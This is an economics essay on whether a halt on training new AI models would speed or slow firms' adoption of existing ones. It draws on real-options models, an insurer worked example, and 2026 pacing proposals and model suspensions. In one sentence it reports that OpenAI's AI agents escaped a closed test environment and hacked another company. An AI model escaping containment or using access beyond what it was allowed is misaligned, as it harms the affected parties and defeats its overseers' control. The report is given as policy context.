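# How a halt on training new AI models would change incentives to adopt and build on existing ones

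## What a training halt would stop, and the terms that matter for adoption

A training halt is a rule or agreement that stops the training of AI models more capable than those that already exist, either for a set period or indefinitely. Banks, hospitals and software firms could keep using today's models, and firms that have never used one could start, but they would get the next, better model late or not at all. It is not obvious whether this would lead them to adopt today's models faster or more slowly, and there are serious arguments for both.

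To train a model, a company runs very large amounts of text, code and images through thousands of specialised chips while an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, which are billions of internal numbers. Later stages refine the model. In reinforcement learning (RL), for instance, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. Inference is running the trained model to serve users, which leaves the weights unchanged. Training and inference use largely the same chips, so a company that stops training frees up computing power, or "compute", for other uses. An existing model is any model whose training was complete when the halt began, whether or not the public had access to it.

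Adoption means putting a model into regular work. An insurer that buys 5,000 licences has given its staff access, and a team that spends an afternoon summarising old claims with the model has tried it out. The insurer has adopted the model once it uses it to process claims every day. The integration cost is the one-off cost of connecting the model to the claims database, writing its instructions, testing its answers against past cases and deciding which answers a person must still check.

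### Two claims about the effect

The stability claim is that a halt would speed adoption because the models on sale would change less often. Models now improve quickly, and vendors (here, the companies that train models and sell access to them) keep replacing and withdrawing old ones. An insurer that pays its integration cost in March may learn in September that its model will soon stop working. It then faces a migration, which means moving the working system to another model, retesting it and rewriting its instructions. Or the insurer may hold off in March because it expects a better model to be on sale by Christmas. Economists call the value of holding off the "option to wait". With no better model on the way, the insurer would have much less to wait for, and its engineers could spend their time on new uses instead of migrations.

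The funding claim, by contrast, is that a halt would slow adoption. Vendors make existing models attractive with low prices, free tiers, credits and engineers on loan to large customers. Where these cost the vendor more than it charges, they are a vendor subsidy. On this view, investors pay for the subsidy because they expect far more capable models later. Product companies, which sell software built on models that someone else trained, raise money on the same expectation. If a halt removed that expectation, the money and effort would go too, and adoption would slow even though nobody had forbidden it. When AI shares fell on 14 September 2026 after prominent calls for a slowdown, investors feared, among other things, that slower development would limit AI's spread, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *美科技领袖呼吁放缓AI开发，全球AI股普跌* (2026).

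Both claims can be true. A hospital that pays full price for a finished tool would lose little if subsidies ended, but a start-up that depends on credits may not survive long enough to benefit from the stability.

### From the "AI summer" to the calls for pacing

The stability claim comes from *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology. The letter's more than 31,000 signatories wanted every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Near the end, they looked forward to an "AI summer" in which people would "reap the rewards, engineer these systems for the clear benefit of all" and society would have time to adapt. Nine days later, the institute explained in *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023)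 that systems already on the market would stay in use.

The signatories hoped for an AI summer but did not explain how a halt would produce one. They did not discuss firms holding back until the next release, or what migrations cost. The economic argument about waiting supplies that explanation, but it needs its own evidence.

Brookings' *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems*, an early reply to calls for a halt, objected first that a nationwide stop would delay benefits in drug development, medical diagnosis and weather forecasting, and would do real harm to education and access to legal services. Some of the lost benefits could not be counted because nobody could have foreseen them. This is a fair objection, but it concerns models that do not exist yet. A school that would have taught with the next model loses something under a halt, but it may still make more use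 of the current one. Anyone estimating the effect on adoption therefore has to choose what to count, because the number of firms regularly using a model could rise in the same year that the total benefit from AI falls short of what it would have been without a halt.

For a while the people pressing for a slowdown were mostly sceptics, academics and local opponents of data centres. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* recounts that by the summer of 2026 they included co-founders and chief scientists of the leading laboratories. In June, according to Semafor, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause work on frontier models, meaning the most capable ones. In July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a closed test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company.

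A week after that disclosure, more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and other companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for deliberately slowing AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

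Anthropic's chief executive went further in September. Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the rate at which they make models more capable, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and safety work was falling behind. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* that within hours OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier", and that Elon Musk also backed the call.

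Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He thought the 2023 proposal had made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. In November he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) instead outlines legislation that would require risk assessments, testing, outside evaluators inside each company, and speed limits to keep AI from fully taking over the work of improving itself. Critics who want more caution have also attacked this approach. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls the safety standard that Anthropic is racing towards "still woefully inadequate".

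The most prominent proposals of 2026 call for slower training, and a full halt remains the more radical idea. If training only slows, the next model still arrives, but later, so firms that prefer to wait can still wait for it and investors can still fund its development. A forecaster who estimates the effects of a full halt and applies that estimate to Amodei's plan will probably overstate the effects on both stability and funding.

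### A worked case

People who agree on all the facts about adoption can still reach opposite conclusions if they have different halts in mind. Any estimate therefore has to start with assumptions about what the halt stops, whom it binds, when it ends, whether people believe that date, and what happens to the computing power that training no longer uses.

The most concrete proposals to test these on are in *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress. It describes several ways for the US government to slow its own companies. The simplest is a temporary pause. One way to enforce it is to make each frontier company devote 100% of its compute to inference for outside customers and leave idle any compute it cannot sell this way, so that no chips are available for training.

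A more permanent regime would require companies to spend at least 70% of their compute on outside customers and at least 25% on safety research. They would have to publish that research, including code, with limited exceptions. The regime requires publication because a regulator cannot reliably tell safety research from research that makes models more capable, and a company that must share its findings with every competitor has little reason to pass off capability research as safety research. Companies could spend the remaining 5% on making models more capable. AI Futures Project assumes that the safety research will produce about as much capability progress as another 5% of compute would, so the regime is roughly equivalent to a 90% minimum for inference.

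Only the pause is a training halt in the sense used here. Under the 70/25 regime, models keep improving but more slowly, which is closer to what Amodei wants. The group models the regime as beginning once AI can do all of a company's software engineering, which its members' median forecasts put between 2027 and 2030.

### Scope

New training runs are the obvious target of a halt, but even for these it is hard to define what should be banned. Brookings asked what measure of size would define a forbidden system, who would measure it, and whether developers might reach the same power with smaller systems. The Future of Life Institute suggested a threshold on the amount of computation in a run. The pause in the AI Futures proposals avoids most of these problems by regulating chips instead of models. If every chip is being used to serve customers, nobody has to decide which training run is too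 big.

Further training of existing models gets less attention than training new ones, but it probably matters more to a firm that has built on one. The 2023 signatories wanted this work to continue, and even expand, to make current systems more accurate, robust and trustworthy. A rule reserving 100% of compute for inference, read literally, would end it. In June 2026, for example, a government order had taken Fable 5, Anthropic's newest public model, off the market. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how the company trained a better safety classifier, a small AI system that screens requests, to block the weakness that had alarmed officials. Anthropic could not have done so if all its compute had been reserved for customers. AI Futures Project concedes that a pause should leave room for safety work if possible, and that policing this exception would be difficult. A strict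 rule would give adopters a model that does not change, faults included, while a looser one would let the vendor repair the faults but also keep changing the model under a finished product.

Models that a company has finished but not released also count as existing under the definition above. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September and revealed within days that a stronger, unreleased model had proved one of mathematics' Millennium Prize problems. If a halt forbids releasing such models, the models available to customers are fixed from the first day. If it allows their release, customers can expect at least one more jump in quality after the halt starts, and some will sensibly wait for it before adopting.

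Governments can also restrict a model's release without restricting training. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that US officials asked OpenAI in mid-2026 to limit the rollout of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Restrictions on laboratories can also benefit customers. Another AI Futures proposal would let companies use only models at least nine months old for their own AI research. The group expects that the public would then usually get a new model before its maker could use it to build the next one.

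### The end date

Proposed halts range in length from six months to indefinite. The 2023 signatories asked for at least six months, and the Future of Life Institute acknowledged within days that the governance work it wanted would take longer. In 2025 the institute published a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that the work can proceed safely. AI Futures Project thinks that the United States acting alone could gain about a year, and that an international agreement could gain years and potentially decades.

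A firm plans around the date it expects a halt to end, even if the law gives a different one. Brookings described a "What Next?" problem, in which people would argue near the end of a six-month moratorium over whether to extend it, lift it or adopt different rules, while companies struggled to decide on hiring, research and products. For adoption, this objection is more damaging than the one about delayed benefits. Suppose the insurer needs nine months to integrate a model. A six-month halt would end before its system went live. If the halt might be renewed, the insurer has neither a stable platform nor a date for the next model, and waiting looks as attractive as before. A credible five-year halt would cover the integration and several years of use.

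A drawback of a longer halt is that existing systems could go out of date abruptly when it ends. AI Futures warns that companies might use a pause to prepare training data for later, and that their engineers would keep finding cheaper ways to run existing models. Under a long international agreement, unused chips could also pile up, and progress might be very fast once the agreement broke down. A firm that expects this will worry less if its system has paid for itself by then.

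### Coverage

If one country halts training, the frontier stops advancing only until another country catches up. Brookings made this point in its reply to the letter, and the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, made it again in September 2026: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." AI Futures Project estimates that the American lead over China is four to eight months, and that Chinese companies would need about a year to catch up if American ones halted. Catching up would take longer than the lead because Chinese developers gain much of their progress from American work, partly by distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs), and a halt would leave them less to copy.

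These are rough judgements by a group that favours pacing, and the one-year figure in particular is a guess about how rivals would behave without their best source. If they are right, the best model available under a US-only halt would not improve for about a year, and then better models would come from China. Some buyers could not use those models for legal or security reasons.

A halt's coverage also affects when firms expect it to end. AI Futures Project says the United States could speed up again if Chinese dominance looked imminent. Few firms would therefore expect a US-only halt with an official length of three years to last that long.

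Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download and run, complicate this further. Axios lists Chinese open-weight models among the reasons American laboratories fear slowing down alone. If a halt does not cover new open-weight models, the frontier will soon advance again. A halt that does cover them must still deal with the copies already in circulation, which thousands of firms could train further on their own or rented machines. The AI Futures plan relies on auditors with deep access to a handful of large companies, who would not see this training. However, no vendor can withdraw a model that a firm has already downloaded, so firms that want a fixed platform can have one today if they accept somewhat lower quality.

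In 2023, Brookings doubted that a government could enforce a halt even on the large companies. It argued that no federal or state body had clear authority to impose a moratorium, that the courts would hear a challenge at once, and that violations would be nearly impossible to detect without a whistleblower. AI Futures Project believes that the US government could require a pause now with little preparation, using auditors who have the access of privileged employees, protection for whistleblowers and harsh penalties. Its view on detection has gained support, since Anthropic has committed to taking in outside evaluators and Altman has promised the same for OpenAI. The legal doubt is harder to dismiss, and a halt that a court might strike down would also have an end date nobody could trust.

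### The freed computing power

The capacity available for existing models depends on how vendors use the freed compute. Suppose a hypothetical vendor now uses 40% of its compute to serve customers and 60% for training and research. Under the 100% rule, it could use all of its compute to serve customers, two and a half times as much as before. Under the 70/25 regime, it would have to use at least 70%, or 1.75 times as much. If the share now going to customers is *s*, capacity for them can grow by a factor of 1/*s* under the 100% rule and must grow by at least 0.7/*s* under the 70/25 regime, although a vendor that already spends 70% on customers would not have to add anything. How far the extra capacity lowers prices also depends on demand, but the first figure to find is each vendor's starting share, since it will vary.

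A company could get around the rules by having an outside firm generate training data on its models, counting this as customer inference, and buying the data back for use when the pause ends. It could also save records of ordinary customers' use for later training. To prevent this, the AI Futures proposal would have companies agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on customer data. The second promise would benefit firms with confidential records, and it might remove one of their reasons for not using a model for real work.

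All of this assumes the chips stay on. The authors fear that an international pause imposed without preparation might be too hard to verify chip by chip, and that each country might have to shut down the large majority of its AI chips for a time. Inference would then become scarce along with training. Existing models would remain legal, but fewer people could run them, which is close to the opposite of an AI summer. The authors think countries could avoid this by preparing, for example by refitting data centres so that they can run models but not train them. Anyone estimating the effects of an international halt should state whether they assume the chips stay on.

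### Two stoppages in 2026

No government has yet imposed a training halt, so there is no direct evidence of how one would change incentives to adopt and build on existing models. Two events of 2026 look like partial precedents, and people are likely to cite both.

The nearer case is OpenAI's pause in August. On 7 August the company said that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, a model then in development, and would slow the work until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave the details on 18 August. The company had stopped RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, while it tested and hardened its research systems. Its largest planned RL run was still on hold. Smaller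 training runs continued, as did some work on Astra under the strictest security, but a significant number of other Astra workloads waited.

This resembled a general training halt in one respect, because part of the training stopped and OpenAI announced no withdrawal of the models that customers were using. It also shows that the scope of a halt would be hard to define in practice. If a general halt had begun on 18 August, lawyers could have argued for months over whether a half-tested Astra was an existing model. However, the episode is almost no use as evidence about adoption. It was voluntary, it covered one company and mainly one stage of training, and rivals were free to carry on. GPT-6 Astra came out in early September, a little over two weeks after the post, so no customer had time to conclude that the next model was not coming. Both the stability claim and the funding claim depend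 on customers reaching that conclusion.

The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was almost the reverse. Anthropic released the two models on 9 June 2026, Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, for a small group of cybersecurity partners. On 12 June the US government ordered the company under export-control law to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). Its other models stayed available. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and general access returned the next day. *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* (McCann, 2026) puts the length of the suspension at 19 days.

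In this case a government removed existing models but did not restrict training, so the episode is not evidence of how firms would behave if they kept their current models but lost the prospect of better ones. It does resemble a halt in that it was sudden and customers had no end date to plan around. It is also relevant to the legal argument because, whatever the doubts about a moratorium on training, the US government found a way to remove a commercial model from the market within hours.

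Fable 5's withdrawal probably did less damage to adopters than withdrawing a model after two years of daily use would. It had been on sale for three days, too short a time for most firms to have put it into regular work, and they could go back to the models they had been using the week before. Even so, the law firm Greenberg Traurig warned companies that had built models like Fable 5 into internal tools and autonomous agents that they might need controls on who could reach them, directly or through software that forwards requests automatically. Such controls add to the cost of integrating any model a government might single out later, and the most capable existing models are the most likely to be singled out.

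The product customers got back was also slightly different. Anthropic wrote that the new classifier blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but that it also stopped more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging and passed them to the older Opus 4.8. A firm that had tested Fable 5 on such work in its first three days would have had to test it again in July.

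## Working out when a halt makes a firm adopt sooner

Neither stoppage of 2026 lasted long enough to show what firms do once they stop expecting a better AI model. But economists have studied for fifty years how expected improvements affect the timing of a purchase, and their models can be run without those improvements.

### Why a firm may put off a purchase that would pay

The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg made the basic argument in 1976, in a paper reprinted as *On technological expectations* (1983). He wanted to explain why firms adopt new technologies when they do, and pointed out that behaviour that looks irrational under one set of expectations can be sensible under another. Putting off buying a better machine would seem a mistake if technology stood still, but firms expect it to keep changing, and a manager who buys this year's machine may have to write it off when next year's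 arrives.

In *Technology Diffusion, Public Policy, and Industrial Competitiveness*, David pointed out a problem for governments. The promise of faster innovation can delay adoption, because early buyers expect to lose more when their equipment becomes obsolete. The stability claim reverses this argument, holding that firms adopt sooner when they expect slower innovation. Before the AI boom, Weiss (1994), in *The Effects of Expectations on Technology Adoption*, tested Rosenberg's view on firms that expected the best available technology to improve and found some support for it.

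A firm in this position is choosing whether to adopt now or later, not whether to adopt at all, as Hall and Khan (2003) emphasise in *Adoption of New Technology*. They apply real options theory, which Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck set out in a 1994 book. The theory covers investments with an uncertain payoff, a cost the investor cannot recover and a date the investor can postpone. An AI integration has all three features. The insurer cannot resell its instructions, test cases or database connections, and it can usually start later.

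*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) gives the example of a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will move to $150 or $50, with equal probability, and stay there. At 10% interest, building now is worth $300 on average, because the widgets are worth $1,100 and the factory costs $800. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $386 today, so the firm should wait even though building now would be profitable on average.

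But if the factory cost less than $642, the firm should build at once, because a year's lost sales would outweigh the benefit of waiting. Likewise, firms already have good reason to adopt very profitable AI systems, so a halt cannot make firms adopt them much sooner. It can only speed up projects that are profitable today but not profitable enough to justify giving up the option to wait.

### Deploy, pilot or wait

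Unlike Pindyck's firm, which waits to avoid a bad outcome, a firm considering AI often waits for a good one, the next model, and can run a trial in the meantime. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models this choice. Gaurav Tewari works for Omega Venture Partners, an investment firm specialising in AI and business software, and discloses that he may hold investments affected by the subject. He chose his numbers to illustrate the model and did not estimate them from real firms, so they can show which way a change pushes a firm, but not how many firms it would affect.

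The model has two dates. At the first, the firm deploys a system, runs a pilot or waits. At the second, it sees how good AI has become and can deploy if it has not already. In each period of use, the system earns *A* × *k* × *m*, where *A* is the value of the task, *k* is the firm's ability to use AI and *m* is the quality of the AI it is using.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
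| *A* | Value of the use case: how important the work is and how often it recurs | 1, later 1.6 |
| *m*₀ | Today's frontier: the quality, cost and reliability of the best AI on sale | 1 |
| *M* | The frontier at the second date, unknown at the first | Expected value *μ* = 1.8 |
| *σ* | Spread of *M* (the standard deviation of the logarithm of the improvement) | 0.45 |
| *k*₀ | The firm's capability at the start: data, skills, checks | 0.8 |
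| *I* | Integration cost | 2 |
| *δ* | Discount factor: what 1 at the second date is worth at the first | 0.95 |
| *d* | Capability the firm gains by running a full system | 0.2 |
| *ℓ* | Capability the firm gains from a pilot | 0.4 |
| *p* | Cost of a pilot | 0.12 |
| *ρ* | Upgrade capture, from 0 to 1 | 0.2 |

Deploying at the first date is worth

*D* = *A k*₀ *m*₀ − *I* + *δ A* (*k*₀ + *d*) [*m*₀ + *ρ* (*μ* − *m*₀)].

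The firm earns the first period's surplus, pays the integration cost, and then earns a second period's surplus with more experience and a slightly better model. The part in square brackets matters most for a halt. Upgrade capture, *ρ*, is the share of later model improvement that an installed system gains without the firm paying the integration cost again. If the frontier moves from 1 to 1.8 and *ρ* is 0.2, the installed system moves only from 1 to 1.16. *ρ* is low for a firm that has tied its instructions, checks and data formats closely to one model, and high for a firm that can swap in a new model, rerun its tests and carry on.

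Waiting is worth

*W* = *δ* E[max(*A k*₀ *M* − *I*, 0)],

where E means the average over all the values that *M* might take. The firm earns nothing in the first period. At the second date it deploys if the surplus exceeds the integration cost, and otherwise walks away with zero. A pilot is worth

*P* = −*p* + *δ* E[max(*A* (*k*₀ + *ℓ*) *M* − *I*, 0)].

Piloting is like waiting, except that the firm pays something up front and has better odds of success, because it reaches the second date knowing more about how to use AI. The firm chooses whichever of *D*, *W* and *P* is largest. A wider spread in *M* raises the value of waiting and piloting, because the firm can deploy if progress goes well and decline if it does not. It doesn't change the value of deploying at the first date, because that firm has already paid and its expected return depends only on the average of *M*.

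What happens if everyone comes to expect slightly faster progress? All three options gain. Waiting gains in proportion to *k*₀ and to the chance that the firm will in fact deploy later, while deploying gains in proportion to *ρ*. Faster progress therefore makes waiting more attractive relative to deploying when

*k*₀ × Pr(*A k*₀ *M* > *I*) > *ρ* (*k*₀ + *d*),

and for a pilot the condition is the same with *k*₀ + *ℓ* in place of *k*₀. Tewari calls this the "AI waiting paradox", because the prospect of better AI makes AI more valuable and immediate deployment relatively less attractive. In the example with *A* = 1, the chance of deploying after a pilot is about 57%. The left side of the pilot condition is then 1.2 × 0.57, or 0.69, against 0.2 on the right, so faster progress favours the pilot strongly. The condition for pure waiting fails, because a firm that has learned nothing would deploy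 only about 5% of the time.

A firm with high upgrade capture avoids the paradox. Tewari derives the level of *ρ* at which deploying now equals the best alternative:

*ρ*\* = (max(*P*, *W*) − *D*₀) / [*δ A* (*k*₀ + *d*) (*μ* − *m*₀)],

where *D*₀ is the value of deploying a system that captures no improvement at all. With these numbers *ρ*\* is about 0.48. A firm that expects to capture more than roughly half of future progress should not hold back, even when progress is fast.

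### The same firm under a halt

Tewari does not discuss halts, but his model can easily be extended to cover one. If no better AI model is coming, the future frontier equals today's, so *M* = *m*₀ = 1 with certainty. Upgrade capture drops out of the formula because there is no improvement to capture. Deploying is then worth 1.75*A* − 2, which is positive when *A* is above about 1.14. Above that point, deploying is also better than piloting or waiting, because with either the firm would lose a period's surplus and no better AI model would arrive to make up for it.

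Without a halt, the best choice for the firm with *A* = 1 is a pilot, worth 0.117, against 0.014 for waiting and −0.098 for deploying. The pilot would lead to deployment at the second date more often than not. Under a halt, deploying is worth −0.25 and a pilot would only waste its cost, so the firm does nothing. Today's model is not good enough for this firm, and a halt prevents the training of a later model that might be.

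With *A* = 1.6, the firm also pilots without a halt. The pilot is worth about 1.26, compared with about 1.04 for deploying and 0.33 for waiting. Under a halt, the firm deploys at once, for a gain of 0.80. It fits the stability claim's description of a firm for which today's model is already profitable and that holds back only because a better one is coming. The halt makes it adopt a full period earlier but leaves it worse off by 0.46, more than a third of what it expected to gain.

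With upgrade capture held at 0.2, the firm's choice at the first date depends on which of three ranges *A* falls in. Below about 0.9, the firm stays out with or without a halt. Between 0.9 and 1.14, it runs a pilot if there is no halt and stays out if there is one. Above 1.14, a halt makes it deploy immediately instead of running a pilot.

Upgrade capture changes the picture again. The table adds firms whose systems would capture 80% of later improvement.

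| Use-case value *A* | Upgrade capture *ρ* | Best choice without a halt | Best choice under a halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.2 | Pilot (0.12) | Nothing (0) |
| 1.0 | 0.8 | Deploy (0.36) | Nothing (0) |
| 1.6 | 0.2 | Pilot (1.26) | Deploy (0.80) |
| 1.6 | 0.8 | Deploy (1.77) | Deploy (0.80) |

Only the third firm adopts sooner. The stability claim does not fit the second firm. Without a halt, that firm deploys now, at a loss in the first period, because it expects its system to improve at little extra cost. A halt removes its reason to start. Such firms may be common among those that have built their systems to make changing models easy. The stability claim therefore applies best to firms whose use case is already profitable and whose system would be expensive to upgrade.

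Some of these results are sensitive to the numbers chosen. With only two dates, every system has at most two periods to earn back its cost. A third period at today's quality would be worth another 0.90 to the firm with *A* = 1, turning its loss of 0.25 into a gain of 0.65. The break-even value of *A* would fall from 1.14 to about 0.75. So whether today's models are already worth adopting depends a good deal on how long a firm expects to use its system, and a long halt might lengthen that time.

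Competition could matter as much. Tewari models it by subtracting the cost of customers lost in the meantime from the value of piloting or waiting. For the firm with *A* = 1.6 and low upgrade capture, a cost above 0.22 would make it deploy today even without a halt. A halt may therefore bring little adoption forward in markets where rivals are already adopting. But competition can also encourage waiting. Hoppe's survey of the theory, *The Timing of New Technology Adoption* (2002), describes how a latecomer can gain when quality keeps improving, by buying a better version than the pioneer did. A halt would remove that advantage, which would give firms in some markets a new reason to adopt sooner.

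This firm would prefer deploying to piloting if the expected improvement fell from 0.8 to just under 0.66, so a slowdown of about a fifth would be enough, without a full halt. Slower training of the kind Amodei proposes could therefore lead some firms to adopt sooner, mainly those already close to indifferent between deploying and piloting.

Tewari's model also leaves out migrations and changes from today's prices, which the wider debate is about. No firm in the model can gain from a halt because none ever faces a migration that a halt could prevent. If vendors raised prices because investors had lost interest, the firm with *A* = 1.6 would still deploy until the rise had taken about 29% of its surplus. A firm nearer the break-even point would stop deploying after a much smaller rise.

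Despite these doubts, a firm's choice is easier to predict under a permanent halt than without one. Without a halt, a forecaster has to estimate how fast AI will progress, how uncertain that progress is, and how much of the benefit from upgrades the firm would capture. The forecaster needs only one judgment if the halt is permanent, which is whether today's model, at the prices expected under the halt, would repay its integration cost over the system's working life.

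### Halts that end

A temporary halt needs a model with more dates. Smith and Ulu (2012), in *Technology Adoption with Uncertain Future Costs and Quality*, compare three ways a buyer might reason. The simplest buyer compares the lifetime benefits of adopting with those of never adopting. A second kind considers waiting but expects to buy only once. The third can buy now and replace the purchase later. For a technology with a one-off cost *c* and a benefit *b* in each period, adopting with *n* periods left is worth

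*b* (1 − *δ*ⁿ) / (1 − *δ*) − *c*.

Smith and Ulu show that a buyer who can buy again later should always take a technology that pays for itself immediately, because the buyer gains in the current period and enters the next one with something better than before. The same argument applies if the rest of the halt is treated as one period. A firm that can recover its integration cost before the halt ends should start now, because it will still be free to buy the next model. But a firm with the money or patience for only one integration may reasonably wait for the better model.

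Suppose the insurer's nine-month integration costs $600,000 and the system then saves it $50,000 a month. The system pays for itself after twelve months of use, or thirteen if the insurer discounts future savings by 1% a month. Suppose also that the insurer will rebuild from scratch when better models arrive. Without discounting, starting early is worthwhile only if at least 21 months of the halt remain, because the insurer needs nine months to build the system and twelve to earn the money back.

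The insurer would find it worthwhile to start at any time in the first 39 months of a five-year halt, but only in the first three months of a two-year one. If it hasn't started by the cutoff, it goes back to waiting, even though the halt is still in force and the same models are on sale. If many firms are in this position, adoption will rise at the beginning of a halt, fade well before the end and jump once new models appear. A forecaster who applied the first year's rate to the whole halt would overstate its effect on adoption.

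The last date on which starting is worthwhile depends on how much of the work a firm can reuse. If the insurer could keep its data connections and test cases, a rebuild might cost $200,000 instead of $600,000. Starting early would then add only $200,000 to its total bill, which it would recover in four months of use, so it could start as late as 13 months before the halt ends. A team that can set up a writing assistant in a week hardly needs to consider the end date. A hospital whose system takes years to recover its cost might need a halt longer than most governments could credibly promise. David cites a study of British industry which found that innovations spread more slowly where firms expected a longer payback. That study was not about halts, but it suggests that firms consider payback time when deciding whether to adopt.

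Uncertainty about the end date does not always make a firm delay. Suppose an open-ended halt has a one in 24 chance of collapsing each month, so that it lasts two years on average. A nine-month integration started at any point during the halt would get about 16 months of use on average before the collapse, counting the cases where it gets none. The insurer needs twelve, so it should start. There is no last worthwhile start date, because the expected time remaining never shrinks, and the insurer learns nothing about how long the halt will last by waiting a month.

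A scheduled decision discourages early adoption more, because the insurer can learn something by waiting. Suppose a six-month halt comes up for renewal and has an even chance of continuing for five more years. If the insurer starts now and the halt continues, it gets 57 months of savings. If the halt lapses, the insurer has wasted the $600,000 integration cost. On average, starting now is worth $825,000. Waiting for the vote, and starting only if the halt continues, is worth $975,000. So the insurer waits, for the same reason as Pindyck's widget firm. It would start now only if the chance of renewal exceeded two thirds, or if the government paid it more than $150,000, a quarter of the integration cost, to start early.

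Pindyck reached the same conclusion about investment policy in general. He argued that stability and credibility may do more to encourage investment than tax incentives, and that when uncertainty is high, the incentives may have to be very large to have much effect. He admitted that the theory did not show how big these effects were in practice and called the lack of empirical work "disturbing". His argument would favour setting the length of a halt at the start and avoiding frequent renewals. That may not suit people who want governments to review a halt often as safety research advances.

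When a firm adopts also depends on whether it expects progress to resume gradually or with a jump after the halt. Smith and Ulu describe an older model by Yves Balcer and Steven Lippman in which a firm replaces its technology once the gap between what it owns and what is on sale passes a threshold. If progress resumed gradually, the gap would take time to reach the threshold, so the insurer might use its old system for another year and could start as late as nine months before the halt ends instead of 21. If years of postponed improvements arrived at once, nearly every firm's gap would pass the threshold at the same time, and no firm could count on using its old system for long after the halt.

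A large stock of postponed improvements therefore makes firms start waiting earlier. Two models in Hoppe's survey support this. In Balcer and Lippman's model, just announcing a new discovery can delay purchases of the current technology, and Weiss's model predicts more postponement when firms expect larger improvements. A vendor that advertised its next model throughout the last year of a halt could slow adoption of its current one, even before training the new model.

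### Reasons to wait that a halt would not remove

Even if a halt were permanent, some firms would wait to adopt, perhaps because they expect integration to get cheaper, for instance as consultants gain experience and software companies sell ready-made connections. In one of Smith and Ulu's examples, a buyer who can buy again later skips a good technology because the next version, though worse, is free. Falling prices for running a model are a weaker reason to wait, because a firm that has already integrated the model can also benefit from them unless its contract fixes the price.

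Firms may also wait to learn from others' results. Hoppe describes economic models in which the first adopter reveals how good a technology is, so every firm would prefer another to go first. A halt could strengthen this motive initially. When AI models change every few months, a rival's results with last year's model are only slightly informative about this year's. With a fixed AI model, the results would stay relevant, and in one of the economic models Hoppe surveys, firms wait for more evidence when it arrives faster. The delay should shrink as evidence accumulates, though, and firms would eventually adopt an AI model that is profitable to use.

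Firms would also still be uncertain about demand, which a training halt would not directly affect. In *Integrating Generative Artificial Intelligence and Humans in Management under Uncertainty*, Liu uses a real-options model and finds that firms switch to AI later when the market is more volatile and sooner when the AI is more likely to perform well. Experience with a fixed model might, however, make firms more confident that it will perform well.

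Waiting to learn about harms differs from all of these because the firm that adopts may not be the one that suffers. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which each sector can switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one. If the technology turns out to be dangerous, some sectors that have switched will be unable to switch back. Waiting makes sense here even if no better product is coming. As time passes without a disaster, society becomes more confident that there will not be one, and it is best to adopt gradually, starting in the sectors where the potential damage is smallest.

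Learning in this model can be slow. If *μ* is now the believed probability that the technology will prove disastrous, and *λ* is the rate at which the disaster would become apparent if it were coming, *μ* falls at the rate *λμ*(1 − *μ*) while no disaster appears. In Acemoglu and Lensman's illustration, *μ* starts at 20% and *λ* is 5% a year, so five years without a disaster would lower *μ* only to about 16%. They assume that learning depends on time and not on how many sectors use the technology. If society learns about harms mainly through use, a halt that increased the use of existing models would help it learn more, but would also leave more sectors exposed if the technology proved harmful.

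Acemoglu and Lensman also find that faster improvement can be a reason for society to adopt a technology more slowly. This resembles Tewari's paradox, but a firm in Tewari's model delays because it wants the better technology, while Acemoglu and Lensman's planner delays because a more capable technology would do more damage if it went wrong. Slower progress could therefore justify wider adoption in both models, though in Acemoglu and Lensman's this holds only when the potential damage is large, and only after an initial period. Their model also requires the new technology to keep improving faster than the old one, so it fits a slowdown better than a complete stop.

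Private firms, however, adopt too quickly in this model if they bear only part of the damage they might cause. A halt that removed their own reasons for waiting could make that problem worse. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxes that differ by sector or, where those are impractical, a ban on using the technology in the most dangerous sectors until the risk is low enough. A government that combined such a ban with a training halt would slow adoption in those sectors, however profitable today's models were.

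## Measuring how much adoption is really being delayed

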